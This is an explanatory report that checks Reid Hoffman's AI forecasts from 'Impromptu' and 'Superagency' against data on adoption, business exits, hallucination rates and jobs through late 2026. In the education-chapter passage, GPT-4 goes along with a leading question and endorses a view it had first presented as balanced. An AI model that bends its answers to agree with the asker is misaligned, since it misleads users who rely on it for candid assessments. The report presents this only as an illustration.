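# Reid Hoffman's AI forecasts from "Impromptu" to "Superagency" and how they have held up

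## Hoffman, his two books and what counts as a forecast

Reid Hoffman is an American entrepreneur and venture capitalist who co-founded LinkedIn and was among the first people to fund OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He has written two optimistic books about artificial intelligence. He wrote *Impromptu* (March 2023) with OpenAI's language model GPT-4, and *Superagency* (January 2025) with the technology writer Greg Beato. Both books make predictions, some specific enough to check by December 2026 and others worded so loosely that no event could contradict them.

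### His stakes in AI

Hoffman lists most of his interests in the introduction to *Superagency*, which the podcast host Rufus Griscom reprinted in *What Could Possibly Go Right?*. He sat on PayPal's founding board, co-founded LinkedIn, and joined Microsoft's board in 2017, after Microsoft bought LinkedIn. He donated to OpenAI when it started as a nonprofit laboratory in 2015, led the first investment round in its for-profit arm in 2019, and served on OpenAI's board from that year until early 2023. In 2022 he and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, founded Inflection AI, which built the chatbot Pi. He has also invested in other AI companies through the venture capital firm Greylock.

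Several of these ties have since loosened. Hoffman left OpenAI's board in the same month that *Impromptu* appeared. Malay Mail (2023) reported that he wanted to avoid conflicts of interest, he said, because Greylock was backing companies that paid OpenAI for its tools. Eight months later, Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board* (2023) cited people familiar with the matter who said that Sam Altman, then OpenAI's chief executive, had insisted that he leave. Either way, Inflection was by then competing with OpenAI.

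Inflection did not work out as Hoffman had planned. Microsoft hired Suleyman, and Hoffman told Goldman (2025), in *Reid Hoffman’s new book touts humanity’s ‘superagency’ over AI*, that the outcome was disappointing. He said he and his partners had concluded that a start-up in their field could not keep training models at the largest scale. The people who wanted to continue that work went to Microsoft, and Inflection kept the technology.

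Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft taps Stripe co-founder John Collison for its board*, reported that Hoffman leaves Microsoft's board in December. The annual meeting is on 8 December, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *微软董事Walmsley放弃2026年连任竞选，董事会规模将缩减至11人* (2026), so he was still a director on 5 December. Dina (2026), in *Reid Hoffman joins Mosaic Ventures as an advisory partner*, explained that he is leaving because of Manas AI, a company he co-founded to discover cancer drugs. Mosaic, a London firm that invests in European AI companies, has invested in Manas, and Hoffman has been an investor in Mosaic from the start.

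Every's *Reid Hoffman Makes Five Predictions About AI In 2026* still introduced Hoffman as a venture capitalist in January 2026. In June, *Reid Hoffman says SpaceX is 'not an AI company'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described him as an investor in both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, and quoted him saying that there was plenty of room for both to win. His 2015 donation to OpenAI brought him a tax deduction but no shares. He later invested in its profit-making arm through his nonprofit foundation, and a spokesperson told Goldman that any gain on those shares will pay for his philanthropy. A rise in OpenAI's value therefore adds less to his own fortune than the phrase "early OpenAI investor" suggests.

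These interests overlap with his forecasts. He predicted that AI assistants would spread through professional work while he was a director of Microsoft, which sells assistants under the name Copilot. A footnote in *Impromptu* discloses the board seat. He launched Manas on 27 January 2025, the day before *Superagency* went on sale, and in its description of that book the publisher looks forward to researchers rapidly finding cures for cancer. Meyer (2023) had already reported that corporate governance experts wanted some of Silicon Valley's most powerful figures to step down over conflicts of interest on technology companies' boards, and used Hoffman as an example.

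In the introduction that Griscom reprinted, Hoffman writes that some will say his roles give him a lasting reason to talk up the benefits of AI and play down the dangers. He replies that he invests because he believes in the technology, and that his involvement has let him see the progress first-hand. The first part of the reply doesn't remove the problem, because an investor who started from conviction still gains when other people come to share it. The second part is stronger, because Hoffman was using GPT-4 about eight months before *Impromptu* appeared, and someone with that kind of access may well see things coming that outsiders miss. His forecasts therefore deserve attention, but they also need checking against evidence he did not supply.

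### A travelog written with GPT-4

Hoffman first tested GPT-4 in July 2022 by asking it how many restaurant inspectors it takes to change a lightbulb. An older model, GPT-3, had answered with a worn line about the bulb having to want to change. GPT-4 answered that it takes four inspectors, the last of whom writes a citation for using the wrong wattage. It also produced versions in the style of Jerry Seinfeld and the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, and Hoffman thought the Seinfeld version was pretty good.

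GPT-4 is a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce language by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Hoffman illustrates this with the Gettysburg Address. He bet that ChatGPT, which then ran on an older model, would give the speech's ninth sentence when asked for the fifth. People quote the ninth far more often, so it probably appears more often in the training text. GPT-4 listed the sentences in order and gave the right one. Hoffman thought it was still predicting, only better. Prediction also explains what the field calls hallucinations, false or invented statements that a model presents as fact, because a likely continuation can be untrue.

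After a few weeks Hoffman decided to write a book about GPT-4 with GPT-4, but then hesitated because he thought the industry was moving so fast that any book about it would be obsolete before he began. He resolved this by treating the project as a travelog, an informal and "decidedly not definitive" snapshot, and he acknowledged the "brief half-life" of its relevance. OpenAI released ChatGPT about a month after he chose to go ahead, so he made that choice around October 2022 and had about five months for the whole book. The disclaimer is fair for his descriptions of particular products, but less so for his forecasts about the next few years, which are supposed to outlast those products.

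The ten chapters cover education, creativity, justice, journalism, social media and work, among other subjects. They mix Hoffman's prose with his prompts and GPT-4's replies, some of them shortened, so anyone looking for his forecasts has to separate his words from GPT-4's. In the education chapter, Hoffman asks for the benefits and drawbacks of New York City's decision to ban ChatGPT in its schools, and GPT-4 gives a balanced list. He then asks whether it is fair to say that the model sees the ban as doing more harm than good, and GPT-4 says yes. That reply shows how easily a leading question steers a language model, but it isn't evidence of what Hoffman expected to happen. Neither are the statistics in other replies, such as a claim that replacing the weakest 5 percent of teachers could add $100 trillion to American output over eighty years.

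Only Hoffman's own statements and the GPT-4 replies he adopts in his own voice count as his forecasts. He adopts at least one such reply. When asked how people should treat a powerful language model, GPT-4 answered that they should see it as a tool, not as a source of truth or authority, and use it with caution, curiosity and responsibility. Hoffman writes that he thinks this is the correct perspective.

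The book's central idea follows from that exchange. Hoffman considers a model a less powerful tool when it does all the work without oversight. When people use it as a copilot, directing and checking its work, its speed and breadth add to their judgment and creativity, and it amplifies human labour that it might otherwise have replaced. He calls adopting this outlook an "AHA!" moment, for "Amplifying Human Abilities". He sees it as a choice rather than a given, so much of *Impromptu* is advice about how to use AI, with predictions scattered through it. One of the firmer predictions is that within a few years the copilot will be "somewhere between useful and essential" to most professionals.

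Soon afterwards, he distinguished copilots from more independent systems. In Conversations with Tyler's *Reid Hoffman on the Possibilities of AI (Ep. 183)* (2023), recorded that May with the economist Tyler Cowen, he said of AI as a copilot that "we should just do it", but that we should be careful about crossing into autonomy. He had in mind programs that earn money with no owner or improve themselves unsupervised. The distinction matters more now because much of the industry has moved towards agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

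### From personal gain to superagency

*Superagency* extends the argument from the single user to society. In an interview, *Why Reid Hoffman feels optimistic about our AI future* (2025), Hoffman said that *Impromptu* had mostly set out to show that AI can amplify intelligence, and had not dealt much with people's concerns. The second book is about what he calls "superagency", the benefit to everyone when millions of people gain new abilities from a powerful technology at the same time. His standard example is the car. It lets its owner travel farther, but it also lets a doctor make house calls, which helps patients who cannot leave home and may not own a car.

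Much of Hoffman's argument rests on history. The introduction reprinted by Griscom opens with past fears about new technology. Fifteenth-century critics thought the printing press would spread heresy and misinformation. Later critics thought the telephone would replace visits in person, and that the car was destroying family life because young men were saving for a Model T instead of marrying. In 1961 *Time* reported that labour experts believed automation would keep adding to the "permanently unemployed". Hoffman points out that American unemployment is lower now than it was then.

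The comparison makes his case look slightly stronger than it is, because the United States was only just coming out of a recession in 1961. A larger problem is that he picks inventions that became mainstays of modern life, and such a list will always show that the people who feared them were too gloomy. Hoffman reports the objection that AI differs in kind because it can imitate parts of human intelligence and may come to act on its own, and he partly accepts it. In a talk described in Knowledge at Wharton's *Embracing AI*, he said that what particularly frightens people about AI is that "it's an agent", and that the change will come faster than any before it. He told Goldman that the transition would be painful, as it had been with every such technology, and that when cars arrive, people lose some freedom to ride a horse down the street but gain the freedom to go much farther. His analogies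 indicate the direction of change, but not how long the transition will take or who will bear its losses.

Hoffman proposes steering by what he calls a techno-humanist compass, a preference for technologies that widen people's ability to make choices and influence their own lives. He contrasts it with a blueprint, because he thinks experts and regulators cannot design the future in detail. In practice, he favors iterative deployment, a term he takes from OpenAI, which means releasing AI systems early and in steps so that public use shows what needs fixing. He compares global coordination to herding armed cats, and is skeptical of bans and pauses because rival companies and countries would have to keep to them.

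Hoffman also sorts opinion about AI into four camps. In Knowledge at Wharton's summary, doomers think AI threatens human existence and want to stop it; gloomers see an inevitable slide into job loss and human displacement; zoomers want to go at full speed; and bloomers, among whom Hoffman counts himself, press on while "tapping the brakes". These labels mix what people expect with what they want done. Someone who puts the risk of extinction quite high could still favour releasing AI in careful steps, and would then share the doomers' expectations but support the bloomers' policy. The scheme also helps Hoffman by making his own position the moderate one. "Bloomer" describes an attitude rather than a prediction, so no event could prove it right or wrong.

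### How to grade the forecasts

Hoffman is wary of forecasting. In the introduction that Griscom reprinted, he writes that optimists and pessimists alike find it hard to foresee the future accurately. In Every's *Transcript* (2026), he says that he tries to avoid making predictions, though the episode is devoted to them. He tends to be more definite in interviews than in his books. When Cowen asked him in 2023 how many games he would create himself with AI, he said at least a thousand. He gave no date, so this forecast can hardly be proved wrong.

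A checkable forecast is a prediction with an outcome, and preferably a date, against which a reader can find it right or wrong. Statements about what AI could do, or what people ought to do with it, are not forecasts unless Hoffman also says that the thing will happen. Where he gives a span of time, it runs from the day he published or spoke. Each forecast then receives one of four verdicts:

- Held up, if the outcome came about as he described it.
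- Failed, if it did not.
- Undecided, if its date has not come or the evidence conflicts.
- Too vague to grade, if nobody could say what would count against it.

Two sentences from *Impromptu* show the difference. On page 82, in the chapter on journalism, Hoffman expects hallucination rates to be much lower "in a year or two". "Much lower" leaves some room for argument, but the forecast is specific enough to check. Researchers can measure the share of statements that are false or invented in the models of early 2023, then compare it with the share at the deadline of about March 2025.

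On page 22 Hoffman writes that people's power to change things for the better is "about to get the biggest boost it's ever had", which is too vague to grade. Nobody has a measure of that power, so nobody can rank this boost against those from printing or electricity. "About to" sets no deadline. The sentence also makes the boost conditional on people making the right decisions and choosing the right paths, so if it never came, a defender could say that people had chosen badly.

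## Forecasts of adoption, business and reliability against usage and market records

### Use at work, and dependence on it

On page 5 of *Impromptu*, Hoffman forecasts that GPT-4 will be between useful and essential to most professionals "within a few years" and that people without it will be "working at a great disadvantage". "A few years" from March 2023 suggests three or four, which puts the deadline between March 2026 and March 2027. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, so a fair reading of the forecast also covers the assistants that replaced it.

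Hoffman cites 100 million monthly users of ChatGPT for early 2023. By early December 2026 it had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news brief that cites Bloomberg. Monthly users have therefore risen at least twelvefold, since the weekly count misses most people who open ChatGPT only once a month. OpenAI had hoped for even faster growth, with an original target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026).

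These totals include students and people planning holidays, so surveys of workers are a better test of Hoffman's claim. The polling company Gallup has tracked AI use among American employees since 2023. The table combines figures from Gallup's *AI Use at Work Has Nearly Doubled in Two Years* with the August 2026 figures in its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Share of US employees who use AI at work | 2023 | 2025 | August 2026 |
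|---|---|---|---|
| A few times a year or more | 21% | 40% | 53% |
| A few times a week or more | 11% | 19% | 32% |
| Daily | no figure | 8% | 16% |

Not all surveys show the same trend. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* mentions one by Hartley and colleagues in which AI use at work fell.

Gallup's averages also cover all kinds of jobs, from programmer to janitor, while Hoffman was writing mainly about professionals. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, broke use down by occupation in a national survey of about 5,000 people per round. In May 2026, 45 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs. Across the four rounds from August 2025, the rate was about 80 percent among chief executives and personal financial advisers and 79 percent among software developers, but only 8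 percent among receptionists. Roughly 40 percent of the workforce is in occupations where more than half of workers use it. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because people may not notice AI built into other software.

Bick and colleagues call this pattern "widespread but shallow". Only one occupation in six has an AI usage rate above 70 percent. The task with the highest rate is reading documents for technical information, and 61 percent of the people who do it use AI for it.

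None of this shows that people depend on AI. A worker depends on a tool if losing it would seriously hurt the work, but someone who uses a chatbot twice a year also counts as a user. Working hours give a rough idea of the difference between use and dependence. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reported from the same survey that generative AI accounted for 6.3 percent of all work hours in May 2026 and saved time equal to 2.2 percent. In a 40-hour week, that is about two and a half hours of use and 53 minutes saved, averaged over users and non-users. If the savings all go to the 45 percent who use it, they save an average of nearly two hours a week each. Workers estimated these savings themselves, so the figures could be too high or too low.

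*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) reports that the time saved by using AI rose from 1.6 percent of work hours in early 2025 to 2.2 percent a year later. It is less clear whether individual users are relying on AI more. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of task over time, but Bick and colleagues found that weekly hours among people who use AI for work had stayed flat since late 2024. OpenAI's data cover individual plans and include private use, which may explain some of the difference.

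Employees' accounts suggest that AI is more useful than essential. In Gallup's May 2026 poll, 65 percent of employees whose employers had introduced AI said it had helped their productivity, but only 14 percent strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, Kemp (2026) reported for Gallup that frequent users say they spend less time searching and writing, but most see no change in collaboration or mental effort.

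Hoffman's main forecast held up, at the "useful" end of a very wide range. Whether professionals who don't use AI are at a "great disadvantage" is undecided. Two hours a week is a real gain, but going without it is hardly crippling. However, that figure is an average across all workers, and gains may be much larger in some professions. His forecast period also has a few months left to run.

### A platform as big as the internet

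On page 59 Hoffman makes a more ambitious forecast, that GPT will be "the next technology platform", on the scale of the internet and very possibly bigger, and that it is "going to happen fast". He uses "platform" to mean something on which other people build their own applications and services.

Hoffman was right about the speed of adoption. In a blog post quoted by CTV News, OpenAI said it reached more than one billion active users and more than two million businesses less than four years after ChatGPT appeared. His forecast of the scale has held up less well. The United Nations' International Telecommunication Union estimates that about six billion people were online in 2025, and ChatGPT's weekly users come to about a fifth of that. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of a report in the newsletter Big Technology, put search-like questions in ChatGPT at about 20 percent of Google's volume.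 That figure is OpenAI's own and includes every question that triggers a web search.

It is also unclear what Hoffman meant by "GPT". Fortune (2026) reported that ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market fell from 69.1 to 45.3 percent in the year to January 2026, while Google Gemini's rose from 14.7 to 25.2 percent. If he meant OpenAI's models, his platform has been losing market share to rivals even as it grows, but those rivals count in his favour if he meant language models in general. He set no date for reaching the size of the internet, so the forecast is undecided.

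### Dozens of exits above $10 billion

Hoffman's most concrete business forecast, on page 150, is that "we will see dozens of eleven-figure exits" before the end of the decade. He defines these exits as acquisitions or stock market listings at a valuation above $10 billion.

"Dozens" must mean at least 24. From the middle of March 2023 to the end of 2029 is about 81.5 months, of which 44.7 had passed by 5 December 2026. If exits arrived at a steady rate, there should by now have been

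24 × 44.7 ÷ 81.5 ≈ 13.

People who think the decade ends with 2030 would need 11 or 12.

It is harder to decide which companies to count. The sentence doesn't mention AI, but the context and the heading "Investing in AI" leave little doubt that it means AI companies. A strict definition would include only companies whose main product is AI or the computing power for it. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips and listed in March 2025 at about $23 billion, qualifies. So does xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026 at a valuation of $250 billion, although Elon Musk controlled both companies and the investors received SpaceX shares instead of cash. SpaceX also bought the coding tool Cursor, whose maker investors had valued at about $29 billion in late 2025. It has renamed the tool Grok Build, as DevOps.com reported in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build...* (December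 2026). Nvidia's $20 billion deal with the chip designer Groq is a borderline case, because Nvidia licensed the technology and hired Groq's leaders without buying the company.

A loose definition would also include companies that sell to the AI industry or have put AI into their products. The chip designer Arm went public in September 2023, valued at about $54 billion. Google agreed in March 2025 to buy the cloud security company Wiz for $32 billion, and the design software company Figma went public that July, valued at about $19 billion.

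That makes at least three exits on the strict definition and at least seven on the loose one, if Groq counts there. Neither list is exhaustive, and neither reaches 13. But exits bunch together when stock markets are high, so a few good years could bring the total to 13. The forecast will stay undecided until 2029 unless the total passes 24 earlier.

### The companies he named

Straight after this prediction, Hoffman lists seven AI companies that he had backed through Greylock. Four "amplify" human work, in his terms. Tome made slide presentations from written descriptions, Coda organised shared documents, Adept was to let people operate design software in plain language, and Nauto warned drivers of hazards. The other three automate particular tasks. Cresta handles customer service calls, and Nuro and Aurora build self-driving systems.

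Three of the four amplifiers either lost their independence or dropped the product he described. Tome turned to sales software in 2024 and shut down its presentation tool in 2025. Grammarly, the writing-assistant company, agreed to buy Coda in December 2024. Amazon hired Adept's chief executive and much of its staff in June 2024 and licensed the company's technology.

The automating companies have done rather better. Cresta raised another $50 million in November 2024. Nuro gave up its plan to run its own delivery vehicles and now licenses its driving system, with Uber among its partners. Aurora began driverless freight runs in Texas in 2025, but it went public in 2021 and so could not count towards the dozens.

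This counts slightly against the book's main argument, that AI does best when it amplifies people, but seven start-ups are far too few to settle the question. Hoffman offered them as examples of his investments and did not predict that each would succeed, so this report gives no verdict on them.

Hoffman's own company, Inflection, raised $1.3 billion in June 2023, largely to build one of the world's biggest clusters of AI chips and train its own models. Nine months later Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of the staff, in a deal reportedly worth about $650 million. Adept, which had also set out to train large models, ended in much the same way. Investors did fund AI, as Hoffman expected, but the cost of training pushed some start-ups into deals with the largest technology companies. In the January 2026 conversation with Every, Hoffman still placed Inflection's chatbot, Pi, among the leading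 conversational agents, citing its emotional intelligence.

### Hallucination rates by March 2025

Hoffman's forecast of "much lower" hallucination rates was due to be met by about March 2025. He had some grounds for it in OpenAI's figures for two older models, cited in a footnote on page 162. GPT-3 hallucinated 41 percent of the time, and InstructGPT, which OpenAI had refined with human feedback, did so 17 percent of the time.

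The result depends on the task being tested. Vectara, a company that sells AI search tools, has each model summarise a set of short documents, then uses a second model to look for statements the documents don't support. In its early 2025 ranking, GPT-4 had a hallucination rate of 1.8 percent, and Google's newer Gemini 2.0 Flash had less than half that, at 0.7 percent. But the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released that January, had a rate of 14.3 percent. It is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and this evidently did not make its summaries more faithful.

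Summarising is also an easier test, because the model is given the facts. OpenAI's PersonQA test measures how often models hallucinate when they answer questions about public figures from memory. In the safety report OpenAI published with o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, the hallucination rate was 16 percent for the older o1, 33 percent for o3 and 48 percent for o4-mini. OpenAI's explanation for o3 was that it makes more claims overall, and so makes more correct claims and more incorrect ones. Those models came out a month after the deadline, but their results make it hard to argue that hallucination was steadily declining.

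The best models had become much more reliable at summarising a text, but some of the newest had become less reliable at recalling facts. Hoffman's forecast was about language models in general, so this conflicting evidence leaves it undecided.

### Asking questions of the news

Hoffman's main forecast for journalism is that people will like news more when they control how it reaches them, and he suspects they will then want more of it. On pages 85 to 88, he imagines readers asking the *Wall Street Journal* for hundred-word summaries of its most-read technology stories, or asking the *New York Times* to argue against one of its own columnists using only its archive.

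Two years later, the *Digital News Report 2025* from the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism found that only 7 percent of people across the countries surveyed used AI chatbots for news each week, and 15 percent of those under 25. Most of them presumably used general chatbots such as ChatGPT, whereas Hoffman wanted news organisations to put a question box on their own sites, partly to win back readers' trust.

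Low use doesn't refute him either, because his claim is about how much people enjoy news once they can question it. Although the forecast has no date, a newspaper could test it by giving the feature to half its readers and comparing how satisfied each half was and how often they came back.

### The predictions of January 2026

In January 2026, Hoffman made predictions with much shorter deadlines. He made at least six in Every's episode, although its title refers to five, and most were due by the end of the year.

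Hoffman expected agents to spread from coding to "everything else". He said ten to a hundred times more people would know what it is like to leave a computer working and come back to find something useful done. Early growth was fast in coding, where agents were already common. Weekly users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, more than tripled in the first two months of the year, according to ITdaily's *ChatGPT reaches 900 million weekly active users*. That is little evidence about other kinds of work. DoNews reported that in early December OpenAI was still briefing journalists on its plans to extend personal agents. Hoffman also forecast that people would learn to direct whole groups of agents, possibly in the last quarter of 2026 or in 2027. Both forecasts are undecided.

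In coding, Hoffman predicted that the leaders would finish the year close together and that none would stumble. He expected OpenAI, which his interviewer Dan Shipper considered behind Anthropic at the time, to respond. Both companies are still at the front, so the forecast held up for the two main contenders. The result is less clear for Cursor. Hoffman did not expect it to be "just gone", though he agreed with Shipper that it had the hardest path ahead. The product survives under a different name and owner. Hoffman also gave a "pretty high probability" that something would surprise everyone, but that forecast is too vague to grade.

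Hoffman predicted that by the end of 2026, any business that wants to thrive will need to record every meeting and run agents on the recordings to pick out tasks and decide who else should know. This looks wrong as a description of American business. In August only 49 percent of employees told Gallup that their organisation had integrated AI at all, and the rest are unlikely to all work for companies in decline. But the prediction is too vague to grade, because Hoffman also said that a company not doing this by then would be "making excuses", so any counterexample can be dismissed as a company at fault.

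Asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive in 2026, Hoffman joked that AGI is "the AI we haven't invented yet", then said that forms of it already exist. This answer is hard to grade because no outcome could contradict both statements. He did rule out having a fully human-capable software engineer available at the press of a button in 2026. That forecast is also hard to grade because he gave no test for "fully human-capable", but he clearly expected human engineers to keep working, with teams of agents under them.

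He also expected public talk about AI to turn much more negative, with people blaming it for electricity bills, the price of eggs and graduates' trouble finding work. He said that about 98 or 99 percent of the effects people attributed to AI were fictional, and that this share would fall to 90 percent as the real ones began, but he did not explain where these percentages came from. Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026) described Americans in July as apprehensive about AI even as more of them used it at work. That fits his forecast, but a single mid-year report can't show whether the mood got worse, so the forecast remains undecided.

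The last prediction was about biology, where he has money at stake through Manas. He expected developers to build more models of things far removed from human language, with biology the most natural place to start. He thought this might produce a "move 37", a reference to the move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that astonished experts in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. He did not know whether 2026 would bring the full result, but hoped at least for a research lead with, say, a 27 percent chance of turning out to be such a move. The forecast is too vague to grade, because such a lead will probably come to nothing, and the forecast would still stand if it did.

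## Forecasts for work, schools and health against experiments and statistics

### The number of jobs

Hoffman was forecasting AI's effect on jobs before either book appeared. About a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he told a conference that over the next decade AI would amplify people's creativity and productivity without reducing the number of jobs (Koterbski, 2022, *LinkedIn founder and VC Reid Hoffman says ‘human amplification’ via A.I*). *Impromptu*, published three months later, is less optimistic. Its chapter on work forecasts that some jobs will disappear and new ones will appear, sales teams will shrink, and junior consultants will lose the work that teaches them the trade.

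The December 2022 forecast runs to December 2032, so it is still undecided. So far the overall figures support it. American unemployment was 3.5 percent when he spoke and 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Carl Weinberg, an economist Rainey quotes, wasn't worried, because the labour force is shrinking and few people are left to hire. But wages had risen 3 percent in a year while prices rose 3.7 percent, which is odd if workers are scarce. The unemployment rate also leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, and the labour force had shrunk by a million in a year.

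Humlum and Vestergaard ran a more direct test in Denmark for *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accounting, journalism and software development, and matched their answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT appeared, they found no measurable effect on either and could rule out average effects larger than 1 percent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, cites a national study of the United States that also found no discernible link between AI and overall employment.

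The forecast in *Impromptu* that some jobs will disappear and others will be created is too vague to grade, since that happens every year in any economy. Demand for freelancers has already fallen in some fields and risen in others. The safety report cites a study of one online platform where, within four months of ChatGPT's release, writing jobs fell by 2 percent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 percent. Another study found that demand for freelance machine learning programmers rose by 24 percent.

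Hoffman is more specific about sales, where he expects fewer salespeople, each producing more and probably earning more. The nearest good evidence comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant in stages, and found that it raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 percent on average. That fits his forecast of higher output but doesn't show how many salespeople companies will want. Companies that sell AI have needed more of them, at least for now. CNBC reported in December 2024 that Salesforce planned to hire 2,000 people to sell its AI products. Hoffman gave no date for his forecast, and it is still undecided.

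### Young workers

The evidence is much less encouraging for people starting their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States, to compare employment by age and by how exposed each occupation is to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, employment had fallen 13 percent in relative terms since generative AI came into wide use. ADP Research gave software development and customer support as examples of these occupations.

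The revised *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026) covers millions of workers up to June 2026. It finds no sign of job losses across the whole economy, but the gap for young workers has widened steadily to 19 percent. It finds no comparable gap for experienced workers.

The 19 percent figure measures how far young people's employment in exposed occupations has fallen behind their employment in less exposed ones, not the share of jobs lost. If employment in the less exposed occupations had grown by 10 percent, a 19 percent gap would mean that employment in the exposed ones had fallen by about 11 percent, because 1.10 × 0.81 ≈ 0.89.

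*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), in a version updated to 2026, reports that the number of workers under 30 fell by about 9 percent in the most exposed quarter of occupations between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026, and rose by 3 percent in the least exposed quarter. The fall was about 15 percent among young workers without a bachelor's degree, so the decline is not limited to graduates.

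None of these studies can prove that AI is the cause, because none of them randomly assigned AI to occupations. Hoffman told Every that much of the change in employment is companies undoing their hiring mistakes from the COVID years. Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for shocks to individual firms, which should remove the effect of a bad year at a particular company, but not the effect of companies having hired too many junior programmers in 2021. Still, that kind of correction should fade, and the gap was still growing five years later. Payroll records also can't show what happened to the people who were not hired. Some may have found work in other occupations or gone back to university.

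The worry about junior consultants therefore looks like the best supported of Hoffman's forecasts about jobs. The safety report also cites a British study in which firms highly exposed to AI slowed their hiring, particularly for junior positions. But the forecast is still undecided, because none of these studies singles out consulting and a drop in junior hiring is only indirect evidence about training. AI may even help the juniors who are hired, since the least experienced support agents gained the most from their AI assistant.

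Hoffman has since put less weight on this worry. In June 2025, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs, Hoffman acknowledged that graduates were entering the workforce at a rough time (Fortune, 2025). By January 2026, five months after the first payroll study came out, he was comparing talk of a "white-collar bloodbath" to shouting "fire" in a cinema. He also called the claim that AI stops graduates being hired a "meme".

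Hoffman advised graduates to present themselves as AI natives, an advantage over older applicants. Fortune (2025) reported this when unemployment among people aged 22 to 27 had reached 5.8 percent, a four-year high. LinkedIn's chief executive, Daniel Shapero, made a similar point in November 2026 while calling the job market "frozen", according to *LinkedIn CEO warns the job market is ‘frozen’* (Royle, 2026). This may be good advice for an individual applicant, but in the payroll data, the workers in exposed occupations who have kept their jobs are the older ones.

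### The end of nine-to-five

The most widely shared forecast under Hoffman's name is that the nine-to-five job will be extinct by 2034, but it is not clear that he ever made it. Combs (2024) reported in *9 to 5 jobs are evolving, but their demise is exaggerated* that an old interview with Hoffman was circulating again in 2024. The entrepreneur Neal Taparia shared the clip on X, where it received 1.3 million views. The 2034 date came from his post. In the passage Combs quotes, Hoffman says only that people may work in the gig economy or "have two or three gigs", and that this brings opportunity, productivity and uncertainty.

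Success' *LinkedIn Co-Founder Reid Hoffman Predicted the Majority of Traditional 9-5s Might Disappear* (2024) gives a milder version, in which Hoffman predicted in 2017 that most jobs would be flexible within 30 years, or by 2047.

In January 2026, Dan Shipper of Every read Hoffman the 2034 version and said it dated from 2017. Hoffman disputed neither the wording nor the date. He said he had meant a more entrepreneurial way of working, in which people would run AI tools alongside their own work and might put in 120 hours one week and 40 or 10 the next. He thought this was "still on track".

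With that explanation, the forecast is too vague to grade. An accountant on a fixed salary who works late every tax season and leaves an agent running over lunch might already count. The literal version can't be settled until 2034, but it looks very unlikely. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Contingent and Alternative Employment Arrangements* (2024), put independent contractors at 7.4 percent of American workers in 2023, up from 6.9 percent in 2017. Jay Zagorsky, a business professor whom Combs interviewed, pointed out that cleaners and air traffic controllers will go on working fixed shifts, and those two occupations alone would be enough to make "extinct" wrong.

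### Productivity gains of 50 percent

On page 5 of *Impromptu*, Hoffman forecasts that GPT-4 will "massively speed" people's ability to process information and act on it. On page 56 he offers early evidence from two studies in which writers and programmers both became 50 percent more productive. He acknowledges in a footnote that the findings had not yet been peer reviewed. He doesn't name the studies, but two from early 2023 fit his description.

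*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) reports an experiment in which 444 professionals did short writing tasks from their own fields, such as press releases and delicate emails. Those who could use ChatGPT took about 17 minutes on average, compared with 27 for those who could not. They also enjoyed the tasks more, and graders who did not know who had access to ChatGPT rated their work higher.

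The other, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) by Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, asked 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server. Those with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, finished in 71 minutes on average, compared with 161 for the rest. Several of the researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot, and Hoffman was on Microsoft's board at the time.

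"50 percent" describes both results only loosely. The writers cut their time by 37 percent, which means 59 percent more tasks per hour, and the programmers cut theirs by 56 percent, which means more than twice as many. If anything, Hoffman understated the gains. But both experiments used short, self-contained tasks, and nobody had to maintain the results afterwards.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested AI in conditions closer to ordinary work. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for about five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed.

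The developers had expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and after the experiment they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. Sixteen people is a small sample, and they knew their code unusually well, which left less for an assistant to add. But their mistaken estimates matter beyond this trial, because the time savings that workers report in surveys depend on the same kind of judgment.

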